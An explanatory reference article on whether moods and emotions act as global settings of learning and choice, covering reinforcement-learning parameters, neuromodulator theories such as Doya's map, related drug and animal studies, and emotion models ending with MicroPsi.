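# Moods and emotions as global settings of learning and control, in brains and in AI systems

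## What is a mood, and what are the parameters of a learning system?

A mood is an affective state, such as cheerfulness, irritability or gloom, that outlasts its cause, is not about any one obvious thing, and influences many later judgements and actions. Psychologists usually contrast moods with emotions, which tend to be shorter and concern a particular event or thing, such as fear of a dog. Both are forms of affect, the general term for states that feel good or bad. Researchers often describe these states by their valence (how pleasant or unpleasant they are) and their arousal (how activated or calm they are).

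Two related families of theories give moods a useful function. In one, moods and emotions are system-wide adjustments of how an agent learns, explores and weighs the future. In the other, mood is a running estimate of how well things are going compared with what the agent expected. Everyday speech treats moods less kindly, and Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) point out in *Mood as Representation of Momentum* that nobody means "moody" as a compliment. These theories may also apply to other species, since *On the Evolution and Optimality of Mood States* (2013) points to signs in a variety of species that past experience sets an emotional state, which then influences decisions.

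Both families borrow their terms from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Engineers describe the artificial agents they build in the same terms, so we can ask whether a machine has anything that works like a mood without first deciding whether it feels anything.

### Moods and emotions

Most attempts to separate moods from emotions rely on how long the state lasts, whether it is about something, and how widely its effects spread. Researchers agree less on which of these matters. Beedie, Terry and Lane (2005), in *Distinctions between emotion and mood*, asked 106 people outside academia how the two differ and compared their answers with 65 contributions to the academic literature. Among the academic authors, 62% cited duration, 41% cited whether the state is about something, and 31% cited its cause. The lay respondents cited cause most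 often, at 65%, while 40% cited duration.

Duration does not separate moods from emotions well, because some emotions last for days and many bad moods last only a few hours. Verduyn and Lavrijsen (2014), in *Which emotions last longest and why*, had 233 high-school students recall recent episodes from a set of 27 emotions and estimate how long each had lasted. To exclude moods, they told the students that an emotion always starts from a definite event. Half of the students counted an emotion as over when they first stopped feeling it, and half when they had fully recovered from the event. Sadness lasted a median of 48 hours by the first definition and 120 hours by the second, while shame lasted about half an hour by both. These are teenagers' estimates from memory, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

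The psychologist Ortony (2025), in *The Challenge of “Defining” Emotions*, also rejects duration and puts the object in its place. Suppose a government fails to pass a law that someone badly wanted. That person can be sad about the failed law, and this is an emotion with an intentional object, the thing a mental state is about. The same failure can also help to bring on a depressed mood, yet it sounds odd to say that the mood is about the law. The law is the mood's cause, and the mood takes in things in general. Ortony adds that most emotions have no matching mood at all: people feel proud or relieved about something, and nobody spends the afternoon in a relieved mood. (Philosophers dispute whether moods have no object or a very broad one, such as the world as a whole.)

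If moods have no object, cognitive reappraisal should ease them less than it eases emotions, because it works by rethinking the event behind a feeling. *Cognitive Reappraisal is More Effective for Regulating Emotions than Moods* (Meyers, Hu and Tamir, 2025) tested this in a diary study. For ten days, 184 students answered prompts on their phones six times a day, reporting how sad they were, whether the sadness was about something in particular, and how far they had tried to think about things differently. When the sadness had an object, each extra point of rethinking on a nine-point scale went with a later fall of 0.10 points in sadness. When it had none, the change was 0.00. This difference appeared only in data from before 7 October 2023. After war broke out partway through the study, rethinking was not associated with a fall in either kind of sadness. The researchers could not have planned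 for the war, and the result rests on a three-way interaction with a p-value of 0.028, so the study gives the distinction modest support at best.

Moods are also broader than emotions. Someone who is angry with a colleague judges that colleague harshly, while someone in an irritable mood also judges unrelated things harshly, such as the coffee and the train. For Ortony, a mood colours most of what a person experiences and lowers the threshold for matching emotions, so an irritable person needs less provocation to become angry. *Mood modulations of emotional word processing* (2026) describes a common result, affect misattribution, in which people read their own current state into something unrelated that they are judging.

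Moods and emotions can be hard to tell apart. Lane (2026), in *Distinguishing Mood and Emotion*, describes an athlete who is strongly irritable for days from accumulated fatigue and then feels an equally strong surge of anger at a referee's decision. Both states are intense and unpleasant, but Lane separates them by duration and cause because the irritability calls for rest and the anger for a quick shift of attention. Other psychologists doubt that a natural border exists. Dimensional accounts treat affect as a continuous space of valence and arousal, and constructionist accounts hold that people build their emotions from such ingredients and their interpretation of the situation.

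*A Deflationary View of Moods as Self-Sustained Emotional Residues*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis*, denies that moods are a separate type of mental state. On this view, a mood is what remains of an emotion after the main response has ended, and it flares up again easily. Even if that is true, the residue would still linger and spill over onto unrelated things, which is what the learning theories try to explain. Confusing moods with emotions is a bigger problem for research. In *Emotion Regulation Versus Mood Regulation*, Meyers and Tamir conclude from a review that researchers separate the two in theory but often confound them in experiments, so a result about "mood" may concern a brief emotion.

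### A forager among fruit trees

Eldar and colleagues explain their theory of mood with an animal that feeds from fruit trees, and the example also introduces the parameters of a learning system. Suppose the animal expects 4 pieces of fruit from a fig tree and 4 from a plum tree, but finds 10 on the fig tree.

The reward prediction error, written δ, is the reward received (r) minus the reward expected (v):

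δ = r − v = 10 − 4 = 6

The animal now revises its expectation by some fraction of that error. The fraction is the learning rate, α, a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2:

new v = v + αδ = 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.2

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published this rule in 1972, and it remains a standard starting point for models of human choice, as Wilson and Collins (2019) explain in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*. If the fig tree yields 10 again, the error falls to 4.8 and the expectation rises to 6.16. Each further yield of 10 shrinks the error by a fifth and brings the expectation closer to 10.

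A higher α raises the expectation faster, to 8.8 after the first harvest alone if α = 0.8. It also makes the expectation less stable. A single poor harvest of 2 would then lower it to 3.36, whereas the slower learner's expectation would fall only from 5.2 to 4.56. Fast learning suits an orchard that really changes, and slow learning suits one where harvests only vary around a steady average.

Rewards also differ in how far away they are. The discount factor, γ, sets how much of its value a reward keeps for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a tree with 10 pieces of fruit three steps away is worth

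10 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 7.29

to the animal now. If 5 pieces lie within reach and it can have only one of the two meals, it does better to walk. At γ = 0.5 the distant tree is worth 1.25, and the animal stays and eats what is there. Nothing about the orchard has changed between the two cases.

When rewards are delayed, the prediction error needs one more term. It is the reward received, plus the discounted value of the place the animal has reached, minus the value the animal gave the place it left: δ = r + γv(next) − v. An animal can therefore be pleasantly surprised without eating anything. Suppose it moves from a spot three steps from the tree, which it values at only 5, to a spot two steps from the tree, which it correctly values at 8.1. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 8.1 − 5 = 2.29, so the animal raises its estimate of the first spot's value.

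Having learned the values, the animal must still choose. A common model is the softmax rule, which turns values into probabilities:

P(fig) = e^(β × 5.2) / (e^(β × 5.2) + e^(β × 4))

Here β is the inverse temperature, which sets how consistently an agent picks the option it values most. At β = 1, the animal goes to the fig tree, which it estimates to be the better option, 77% of the time. At β = 0.1, it does so 53% of the time, barely above chance. At β = 0, it chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, its probability of choosing the fig tree approaches 100%.

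A low β is useful because the animal's estimates may be out of date. Its estimate for the plum tree is still the old 4, and if the plums have ripened since, it will find out only if it sometimes goes against its own estimates. Choosing an option that currently looks worse, or is unknown, in order to learn about it is called exploration. Softmax produces exploration crudely, by chance.

None of these numbers can be observed directly. Researchers estimate a person's α and β by asking them to choose repeatedly between options such as slot machines, then finding the values that best reproduce their choices. Wilson and Collins describe how such estimates help researchers compare individuals and measure the effects of drugs, brain lesions and illness. They also warn that many experiments are too simple to show whether a learning rate changed partway through, unless they were designed to do so.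 This warning applies to any claim that a mood altered someone's α.

### One signal for every tree

Quantities such as α, γ and β are metaparameters, which govern how a system learns or chooses. They are distinct from what it has learned, which for the animal is a list of values, one per tree. A good harvest of figs raises the fig tree's value from 4 to 5.2 and leaves the plum tree's value at 4.

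In global modulation, a single signal changes α, γ or β everywhere at once. Suppose the animal's α rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Its current expectations stay the same, but its next visit to any tree will change them more. A harvest of 10 figs now raises the expectation from 5.2 to 7.6, instead of 6.16. A harvest of 2 plums lowers that tree's expectation from 4 to 3, instead of 3.6. A fall in β would make the animal's choices more random across the whole orchard, including among trees it has yet to see, and a fall in γ would make every distant tree less attractive.

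Such a signal lets an animal with a thousand trees adjust its response to all of them together when the season changes, instead of learning about each tree separately. The drawback is that the shared setting also applies to trees it does not fit. Neuroscientists have looked for signals of this kind among the neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that the brain releases widely. Eldar and colleagues propose a related idea, in which one mood signal tracks whether rewards are rising or falling and shifts how large every reward seems.

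Global modulation alone does not make a mood. Caffeine, fatigue and a sudden fright might all shift an animal's settings for a while.

### Five marks of a mood

There is no accepted test for whether a system has a mood. The five marks below are a working list made for this reference, so that we can ask the same questions about brains and artificial systems. The list overlaps with published accounts. *Mood and Emotions among Inmates after COVID-19 Pandemic* summarises a theory by Bennett, Davidson and Niv in which mood is integrative (it builds up over many experiences), non-intentional and contextual.

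The list does not require a mood to lack an object, because philosophers dispute whether moods do and because this is hard to establish for a machine. It includes no minimum duration in hours, because sadness can last a long time as an emotion. It also leaves out conscious experience, which Ortony requires for emotions, so a system could show all five marks without experiencing anything.

1. It affects many decisions. The state alters choices about things that have no connection with whatever produced it. A lower β passes, and a higher value for the fig tree fails.

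2. It is driven by the history of outcomes. Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood*, describe the usual model: mood is a sum of past outcomes in which each one counts for less as it recedes. If an outcome loses half its weight at every step, a harvest from three visits ago counts for an eighth of today's. An engineer who turns down an agent's β by hand causes a broad change that fails this mark.

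3. It outlasts its cause. The state persists once the event or input behind it has gone. A reaction that vanishes the moment someone removes the input is only a reaction.

4. It changes how later events are processed. The same ten figs have a different effect on the animal depending on the state it is in when it finds them. A running average of past harvests that feeds into nothing else is a record, and fails. This is also the hardest mark to measure in people. When Carrillo and colleagues simulated mood ratings with realistic noise and then tried to recover the parameters they had put in, the one for mood's effect on perceived outcomes came back poorly, with correlations below 0.40.

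5. It drifts back to a baseline. Eldar and colleagues note that happiness returns to its usual level even after a lottery win. The baseline seems to belong to the person: when 163 healthy volunteers repeated Carrillo and colleagues' tasks two weeks apart, their estimated baseline mood was reasonably stable. Ordinary learned values behave differently. Once the animal has raised the fig tree to 5.2, the value stays at 5.2 until it eats there again.

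## How do brain chemicals set the parameters of learning?

Neuromodulators are well placed to change α, β or γ across a whole brain at once, because small clusters of cells deep in the brain make them and send fibres almost everywhere. All the noradrenaline (called norepinephrine in the US) in the human cortex, for example, comes from one nucleus, the locus coeruleus, which has about 16,000 cells on each side of the brain (Aston-Jones and Cohen, 2005, *An Integrative Theory of Locus Coeruleus-Norepinephrine Function*). Neuromodulators often change how strongly a cell responds to its other inputs, rather than exciting or inhibiting it directly.

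Building on this anatomy, the computational neuroscientist Kenji Doya suggested that four neuromodulators adjust the brain's learning settings. *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion* (Doya, 1999) starts from an engineering problem. An expert had to tune a robot's learning rate and other settings by trial and error, which is why most learning robots of the time worked only in laboratories. Even very simple animals adjust to new surroundings with nobody to tune them, so Doya inferred that the brain can adjust its own learning settings, an ability he called metalearning. Later researchers usually cite the fuller version he published in 2002.

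| Chemical | Quantity | Effect of a rise on the fruit forager |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Reward prediction error (δ) | It raises its estimate of the tree it has just visited |
| Serotonin | Discount factor (γ) | Distant trees become more attractive |
| Noradrenaline | Inverse temperature (β) | It goes more consistently to the tree it values most |
| Acetylcholine | Learning rate (α) | Each harvest changes its expectations more |

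In Doya's scheme, only serotonin, noradrenaline and acetylcholine set metaparameters. Dopamine carries the reward prediction error, which is an input to learning and, unlike a learning rate, can be negative. Doya also proposed treating emotion as the metalearning system.

### The evidence behind the four pairings

Evidence for dopamine's role came from recordings in monkeys, which showed that dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond to unexpected rewards and to cues that predict rewards, as δ does in the equations. The review *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions* describes the resemblance over time as close. The resemblance is weaker for outcomes that are worse than expected. Doya (2008), in *Modulators of decision making*, notes that these neurons fire so slowly at rest that they have little room to slow down when an expected reward fails to arrive.

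The proposal that serotonin sets γ rests on serotonin's link with impulsive behaviour, since an animal with a low γ favours immediate rewards. Later experiments gave this some support. In rats, a drug that blocks serotonin production affected choices between a small reward now and a larger one later. Other researchers lowered or raised people's serotonin by removing or adding tryptophan, the amino acid from which the body makes it. With low serotonin, the ventral (lower) part of the striatum, a region involved in predicting rewards, was more active for immediate rewards. With high serotonin, the dorsal (upper) part was more active for delayed ones. Doya warns that lesion and drug results are far from simple, possibly because the serotonin system regulates itself through feedback.

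The link between noradrenaline and β has a mathematical side. Aston-Jones and Cohen describe an early model in which noradrenaline raises the gain of simulated neurons, meaning how steeply their activity responds to input:

activity = 1 / (1 + e^(−gain × input))

When gain rises, neurons that receive excitation become more active and neurons that receive inhibition become less active, so the contrast between them grows. The softmax rule for a choice between two trees can take the same form:

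P(fig) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (5.2 − 4)))

Here β plays the same role as the gain. If noradrenaline raises the gain of the cells that compare options, it should also make choices more consistent.

The evidence for acetylcholine comes largely from studies of memory. *Acetylcholine = Learning rate (aka plasticity)*, a forum post whose author disclaims expertise, collects several findings. Blocking one class of acetylcholine receptor causes severe amnesia for new events, as we would expect if the learning rate α fell to zero. People who took scopolamine, a drug that blocks acetylcholine, did worse on tasks that required storing something new, but not on those that required recalling old memories or holding something briefly in mind.

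Reinforcement learning theory also gives rules for choosing these settings. *Meta-Learning*, a textbook chapter from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), sets out the main ones. To average over roughly the last N outcomes, a learner needs an α of about 1/N, so the forager's α of 0.2 averages over about five harvests. If the goal is about n steps away, γ should be about 1 − 1/n, which is 0.9 for ten steps. A γ very close to 1 makes individual rewards hard to notice. An orchard that yields one piece of fruit at every step is worth 10 pieces in total at γ = 0.9 but 1,000 at γ = 0.999, where one extra fig barely changes the total. β should start low and rise as the learner's estimates improve.

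### Acetylcholine and noradrenaline as signals of uncertainty

The best α also depends on why an outcome was surprising. A poor harvest from a tree that has always varied should change expectations little, but a poor harvest from a reliable tree may mean that the season has turned. *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention* (Yu and Dayan, 2005) proposes that acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty, the known unreliability of a cue in a familiar setting. In this theory, noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty, which arises when events strongly violate expectations and suggest that the setting itself has changed. In the paper's example, someone uses weather forecasts to decide whether to take an umbrella. The forecasts' usual error rate is expected uncertainty. If El Niño begins and the forecasts suddenly become much worse, that is unexpected uncertainty, and the person may do better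 to consult another source.

They built a model around a laboratory task in which coloured arrows point left or right before a target appears. One colour predicts the target's side with a fixed reliability and the others are irrelevant. The experimenter can change the relevant colour without warning. In the model, the acetylcholine level (ACh) is the estimated chance that the trusted arrow is wrong. The noradrenaline level (NE) is the doubt about whether the trusted colour is still the relevant one. After a wrong prediction, the learner should conclude that the colour has changed if

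NE > ACh / (0.5 + ACh)

If the trusted arrow is wrong only 1% of the time, the threshold is 0.01/0.51, or about 0.02, and a single miss can be enough to convince the learner that the rules have changed. If it is wrong 30% of the time, the threshold rises to 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, and the learner will usually attribute a miss to chance. Acetylcholine and noradrenaline therefore have opposite effects on whether the learner concludes that the rules have changed. But both signal doubt about the arrow, so both make the learner trust it less now.

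Several drug experiments fit the theory. People and animals respond faster to a target when a cue has pointed to the correct side than when it has pointed to the wrong one, and this difference measures how much they rely on the cue. Nicotine, which stimulates acetylcholine receptors, reduced the difference and scopolamine increased it, with larger effects at higher doses. Once subjects had learned the task, noradrenaline drugs had no consistent effect on it, which the theory predicts because the rules never change.

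Noradrenaline matters when the rules change. In one experiment, rats learned to find their way through a maze by its spatial layout, and the experimenters then switched to visual cues without warning. Rats given idazoxan, a drug that boosts noradrenaline, learned the new rule sooner. Yu and Dayan found the same in simulated rats with noradrenaline set 10% above normal. They stress that noradrenaline is not a general aid to learning, because an animal too ready to believe the rules have changed does worse when they have not.

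Yu and Dayan treat the chemicals as estimates of how uncertain the world is, whereas Doya treats them as settings. The right amount of learning follows from these estimates. On Yu and Dayan's account, acetylcholine and noradrenaline both promote learning, so they share control of α.

### Noradrenaline and the decision to look elsewhere

Aston-Jones and Cohen also link noradrenaline with exploration, but they argue that the link depends on timing. Recordings from monkeys performing simple decision tasks showed two patterns of activity in the locus coeruleus. In the phasic mode, the cells fire in short bursts as the animal reaches a decision, and the animal responds accurately. In the tonic mode, their background firing is high, the bursts are absent, and the animal is easily distracted.

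On their theory, the bursts raise gain at the right moment, which helps the animal carry out its current task and ignore irrelevant events (exploitation). Two frontal areas, the anterior cingulate and orbitofrontal cortices, track the costs and benefits of the task. If its value keeps falling, they push the locus coeruleus into the tonic mode. The steady noradrenaline makes the animal less engaged in the task and more likely to try other behaviour, much as a forager might start looking elsewhere when food runs low. Performance therefore follows an inverted U as background firing rises. The animal is drowsy at very low levels, does best at moderate levels and cannot concentrate at high levels.

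So noradrenaline has no fixed relationship to β. A burst makes behaviour more consistent, while a lasting rise can make it less consistent, and a drug that raises noradrenaline all day might push β in either direction. The recordings are better evidence for the two modes than for the purpose Aston-Jones and Cohen give them. A distractible monkey is not necessarily exploring, because it may be learning nothing about the alternatives.

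### Dopamine and the price of idleness

Drugs that raise dopamine make animals act faster and more energetically. This is dopamine's most obvious effect, but the prediction-error theory leaves it out. High doses work almost at once, too quickly for learning to explain the effect. Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006), in *Tonic dopamine*, therefore separated the brief bursts and pauses of dopamine neurons, which carry prediction errors, from the slowly changing background level. They proposed that the background level represents the average reward rate, R, which measures how rich the environment is.

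In their model, a rat chooses what to do and also how long to take over it. Hurrying costs energy, and the cost grows as the time τ shrinks, as C/τ for some constant C. Taking longer has a cost too, because the rat gives up the rewards it could otherwise have collected, on average Rτ. If the reward for the action itself does not depend on τ, the rat should minimise

C/τ + Rτ

which gives the best time as τ = √(C/R).

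Suppose the forager's walk to the next tree has C = 4, and the orchard yields an average of 1 piece of fruit a minute. The best time for the walk is 2 minutes, at a total cost of 4. If the orchard yields 4 pieces a minute, the best time falls to 1 minute. The walk is the same, but the forager now gives up more fruit for each minute it takes.

R is the same whatever the rat is doing, so a rise in R speeds up everything it does. This explains why hungry rats are jumpy. Food is worth more to them, so R is higher, and they hurry even when grooming or pressing a lever for water. Of the quantities in this section, R is the most like a mood as described in the first section, because it is built up from past outcomes and affects actions unrelated to those outcomes.

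A high R can also make an animal look impatient. Suppose the forager can have 10 pieces of fruit in three minutes or 5 pieces in one minute. If R is 1 piece a minute, the large meal is worth 10 − 3 = 7 after subtracting the fruit the animal would otherwise gather in that time, and the small one is worth 5 − 1 = 4, so it should wait. If R is 3 pieces a minute, the meals are worth 1 and 2, and it should take the small one. An observer might conclude that the animal's discount factor, γ, had fallen, although the model doesn't contain one. Doya's 2008 review makes this point about opportunity costs. A drug that changes an animal's patience has therefore not necessarily changed γ.

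Drugs that raise dopamine increase vigour in healthy people, but the reason is less clear. *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016) tested the theory of Niv and colleagues with two tasks in which people weighed effort against reward. The drugs changed how vigorously people acted, but not through opportunity cost. This counts against average reward as the explanation for the link between dopamine and vigour.

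### Drugs and the learning rate

The most direct test of whether neuromodulators adjust α in people used methylphenidate (Ritalin), which raises dopamine and noradrenaline levels in the gaps between cells by slowing their removal. In *Catecholaminergic modulation of meta-learning*, Cook, Swart and colleagues (2019) gave 102 people 20 mg of the drug on one day and a placebo on another. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which was which.

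The participants repeatedly chose between a blue and a green box, one of which was more likely to pay out. In stable phases the odds stayed the same for 50 to 60 trials, and in volatile phases they reversed every 10 to 30 trials. As in a changing orchard, a good learner should use a higher α in the volatile phases. Cook and colleagues fitted a learning model to the choices and found that the drug widened the gap between people's learning rates in volatile and stable phases. The drug seems to have improved people's ability to adjust α to circumstances, which Doya called metalearning.

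This result has two limits. People picked the box with the better odds on 69% of trials with or without the drug, so it did not improve their choices. It also affected only what people learned from their own wins and losses. On each trial, a frame marked one box as the advised choice, and the reliability of this advice also changed over time. Methylphenidate had no significant effect on how people learned whether to trust the advice. A global change in α should have affected both kinds of learning.

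The result also fits Doya's map poorly, because methylphenidate acts on dopamine and noradrenaline, while in the map acetylcholine controls α. Doya had moved away from the strict version by 2003, when he and Nicolas Schweighofer proposed that the brain could set α by comparing two running averages of reward carried by dopamine. *Dorsal anterior cingulate-brainstem ensemble as a reinforcement meta-learner* describes a model in which the locus coeruleus sets the learning rate from the current values and prediction errors. Cook and colleagues' experiment cannot separate the effects of dopamine and noradrenaline because the drug raises both.

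Methamphetamine also raises both, but its effect looks different. *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance* used a model in which a large prediction error on one trial raises the learning rate on the next. The drug weakened this effect, and its influence depended on people's baseline performance. This dependence may be one reason results in this field conflict. If performance follows an inverted U, the same dose could help a person on the left side of the curve and harm one on the right.

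Louise Marshall and colleagues tried to separate the systems in a 2016 experiment that used drugs and a reaction-time task with partly predictable sequences. Neuroscience News' *Three Brain Chemicals Affect How We Handle Uncertainty* reports that their results broadly match Yu and Dayan's theory. Noradrenaline influenced learning about unexpected changes, and acetylcholine affected whether people attributed a surprise to chance or to a change in the rules. Dopamine helped them turn their sense of uncertainty into fast responses.

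### Serotonin and waiting

Experiments on rats and mice have tested the serotonin pairing most closely. In 2011, Doya's group recorded from the dorsal raphe, a main source of the brain's serotonin, and found that cells there fired more while rats kept waiting for food or water. Researchers then used optogenetics, which uses light to switch on chosen types of cell in genetically modified animals. *Serotonergic modulation of cognitive computations* (Doya, Miyazaki and Miyazaki, 2021) reviews the results.

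When the experimenters activated serotonin cells, mice kept their noses in the food port longer while waiting for a reward. The stimulation did not make them poke their noses into the port more often at other times, so it was not simply a reward in itself. It also did not slow their walk to the food, which counts against the idea that serotonin just holds back movement. In a different task, switching these cells off at the moment of choice made mice take small immediate rewards more often, and switching them on had the opposite effect. This is what we would expect if serotonin raised γ.

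Other results were harder to explain in this way. Stimulation prolonged waiting most when a reward was likely but its timing was uncertain. Doya and colleagues therefore proposed that serotonin makes a mouse more confident that the food is coming. Suppose a mouse believes there is a probability p that food will come on this trial, and that by now a fraction F of the deliveries would already have arrived. If nothing has come yet, Bayes' rule gives the probability that food is still on its way:

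p(1 − F) / (p(1 − F) + 1 − p)

With p = 0.75 and F = 0.5, the chance that food is still coming is 60%. If stimulation raises p to 0.9, the chance becomes 82%, and it makes sense to wait longer. If the food always comes at the same moment and that moment has passed, F is 1 and the chance is zero whatever the value of p, which explains why uncertain timing mattered.

The effect also depends on where in the brain serotonin arrives. Stimulating serotonin fibres in the orbitofrontal cortex prolonged waiting almost as much as stimulating the dorsal raphe. In the medial prefrontal cortex, stimulation prolonged waiting only when the timing was uncertain. In the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, it had no effect on waiting, although in the other task it led mice to choose larger, later rewards. Stimulating serotonin cells in another nucleus, the median raphe, increased anxious behaviour.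 Serotonin also affects α. In a foraging task, stimulation made mice learn faster from choices that followed a long pause.

Doya and colleagues now conjecture that serotonin signals how much time and how many resources are available. An animal with plenty of time can learn slowly, explore more and wait for distant rewards, so a single signal would change α, β and γ together. They concede that many observations do not fit. The idea is also hard to test because it is compatible with a wide range of results.

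### One chemical, one parameter?

By the time of Doya's own 2008 review, the evidence had spread beyond four neat pairings. The review groups dozens of studies by the function they bear on. The studies of how delayed rewards are discounted involve dopamine and noradrenaline as well as serotonin, and those of exploration and switching involve serotonin as well as noradrenaline. The entries for the learning rate list only a brain region, the anterior cingulate cortex, and acetylcholine appears nowhere in the list. Doya called the reports "rather equivocal".

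*Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans* (Mkrtchian, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) combined 68 placebo-controlled studies of dopamine drugs and 39 of serotonin drugs, all in healthy volunteers. Raising dopamine increased reward learning or sensitivity by 0.26 standard deviations and vigour by 0.32, as the prediction-error and average-reward theories would suggest. Raising serotonin reduced the discounting of delayed rewards by 0.35 standard deviations, which supports Doya's pairing.

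Some results of the same analysis do not fit Doya's pairings. Dopamine also reduced discounting, though by only 0.08, and serotonin improved learning from punishment by 0.32, a role Doya's map does not give it. The estimate of serotonin's effect on discounting is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.67. Too few studies had estimated learning rates directly to show a clear pattern for dopamine.

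The evidence for the four pairings therefore varies in strength. There is strong evidence that dopamine carries prediction errors, although it also affects vigour. Serotonin makes animals and people more patient, but a change in γ explains only some of the results. Noradrenaline can make an animal stick to its task more or less consistently, depending on the pattern of firing, and it also affects learning. Acetylcholine is important for forming new memories, but the best evidence that people adjust α to suit their circumstances comes from a drug that acts on dopamine and noradrenaline.

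Drugs are also imprecise tools for settling these questions, because they reach the whole brain for hours and cannot imitate a burst that lasts a fraction of a second. Better measurements are becoming possible. The Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *Neuromodulation* page describes work with Read Montague, who measures neuromodulators directly in people during surgery to implant brain electrodes for conditions such as Parkinson's disease.

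Doya's central claim, that widely released chemicals adjust how the brain learns and chooses, has held up, but his strict one-to-one map between chemicals and settings has not. There is also good reason to doubt that evolution would have produced such a map. *Acetylcholine = Learning rate (aka plasticity)* argues that a signal spread through the brain carries information, and that any process that works better with that information is likely to come to depend on it. Uncertainty, average reward and available time each affect what several settings should be. For instance, an animal with little time left before dark should learn quickly, keep to the trees it knows and prefer fruit that is close by.

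## Can an emotion be defined as a pattern of parameter settings?

If widely released chemicals adjust how the whole brain learns and chooses, perhaps emotions are simply such adjustments. In the strong form of this idea, being afraid is nothing more than having one's settings in a certain pattern. In a weaker form, the pattern is only one component of fear.

Doya made a weaker claim than the strong form, proposing that emotion as a whole is the system that adjusts the settings. He did not work out which settings would make up fear or anger. He argued in 1999 that neuroscientists had concentrated on emotions as emergency programmes, such as freezing or escaping, and had paid too little attention to how emotions affect learning. He also suggested that many mental disorders arise when a learning system runs out of control.

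### Emotions as patterns of brain chemicals

Fellous (1999) came closer to this definition in *The Neuromodulatory Basis of Emotion*, which proposed that an emotional state is a pattern of neuromodulation across many brain structures at once, defined by which chemicals are acting and where. Fear would then affect memory by modulating memory circuits, and affect reflexes by modulating reflex pathways. Many researchers at the time were looking for the brain structures that produce each emotion, but Fellous doubted that such "emotional centers" exist, because every candidate also has functions unrelated to emotion. The hypothalamus, for example, regulates hormones and thirst.

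His best example concerns rats that learn to avoid a place or action that brought them a shock. When experimenters injected a drug that blocks noradrenaline's beta receptors into the amygdala after training, the rats remembered the lesson less well, and larger doses had larger effects. Adding noradrenaline reversed the loss. Fellous interprets this to mean that noradrenaline and other chemicals acting in the amygdala set how strongly the rat stores a frightening event, not that the amygdala contains the fear. Differences in that strength would explain why fear comes in degrees.

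Fellous admitted that he had no evidence that such patterns could be used to distinguish emotional states. They might prove too variable for that. In his account, where a chemical acts matters as much as which chemical it is, so a pattern may have hundreds of components, whereas Doya's scheme has a handful of numbers.

The psychiatrist Hugo Lövheim proposed a far simpler pattern in 2012. He took eight basic emotions from the psychologist Silvan Tomkins and placed them at the corners of a cube whose three axes are the levels of serotonin, dopamine and noradrenaline.

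| Emotion | Serotonin | Dopamine | Noradrenaline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shame | Low | Low | Low |
| Distress | Low | Low | High |
| Fear | Low | High | Low |
| Anger | Low | High | High |
| Contempt or disgust | High | Low | Low |
| Surprise | High | Low | High |
| Joy | High | High | Low |
| Interest | High | High | High |

Anger and fear differ only in noradrenaline. If we add Doya's map, in which serotonin sets γ and noradrenaline sets β, both emotions make an animal impatient, but a frightened animal chooses more erratically than an angry one.

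Lövheim published the cube as a hypothesis, and it has obvious difficulties. It assigns low noradrenaline to fear, which fits badly with the rat experiments where noradrenaline strengthens the memory of a frightening event. It also gives each chemical a single level. This leaves out where the chemical acts and whether it is released in bursts or steadily, both of which affect what serotonin and noradrenaline do.

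### Signals that put the whole system into a mode

Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987), in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions*, pictured the mind as many processors, each with its own goal, working at the same time under a top-level controller. They started from the problem that such a system needs a quick way to change priorities when something goes wrong.

They proposed two kinds of internal signal. Propositional signals, such as the message that the door is open, have parts that stand for things. Emotion signals have no such structure and "do not denote anything". They spread through the system like hormones, switching some processors on and others off, which puts the whole system into a mode. In one of their examples, someone watching television alone in a house hears a door open. The fright interrupts the viewing, prepares the person for escape, and keeps them watchful for a while.

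They listed five basic modes, each of which starts at a typical turning point in a plan:

- Happiness begins when subgoals are being met, and the person carries on.
- Sadness follows the failure of a major plan, and the person does nothing or looks for a new one.
- Anxiety begins when something threatens the person's safety, and leads to stopping, watching and perhaps fleeing.
- Anger begins when something frustrates a plan in progress, and leads to trying harder or attacking.
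- Disgust leads to rejecting a substance or withdrawing from it.

Unlike a setting such as β, a mode selects a small set of goals and possible actions. It still comes in degrees, since an emotion is more intense when it captures more of the system. Each mode tends to suppress the others, although a person can swing between two.

In Oatley and Johnson-Laird's theory, signals that carry no message set the mode. They regarded a mode as necessary for an emotion but not sufficient for a full one, which in adults usually includes a conscious judgement about what has happened. Someone can be in an unpleasant mode without being able to say what it means. A speaker may also lean forward and talk loudly, but feel angry only when somebody asks why.

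### Anger and fear in Psi theory

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner built emotion into a complete model of an agent, called Psi theory. The agent acts to satisfy needs such as food, safety, company, competence and certainty. Its emotions arise from the way a few global parameters, called modulators, adapt its thinking and perception to the situation, not from a separate emotion module.

Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist, turned the theory into a computer architecture called MicroPsi. He specified the conditions from which emotional dynamics emerge, instead of programming in each emotion (Bach, 2012, *A Framework for Emergent Emotions, Based on Motivation and Cognitive Modulators*). Slides by Bach (2015) list four modulators. Arousal sets the agent's readiness to act, and resolution sets how much detail it processes. The selection threshold sets how hard it is for another motive to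 displace the current one, and the securing rate sets how often the agent checks its surroundings.

*Extending MicroPsi's Model of Motivation and Emotion for Conversational Agents* (Bach, Coutinho and Lichtinger, 2019) presents a later version that adds valence and dominance (the degree to which the agent controls the situation) and renames the selection threshold "focus". Dominance helps distinguish anger from fear. Grandjean, Sander and Scherer (2008) criticise accounts that use only valence and arousal because they place these two emotions very close together.

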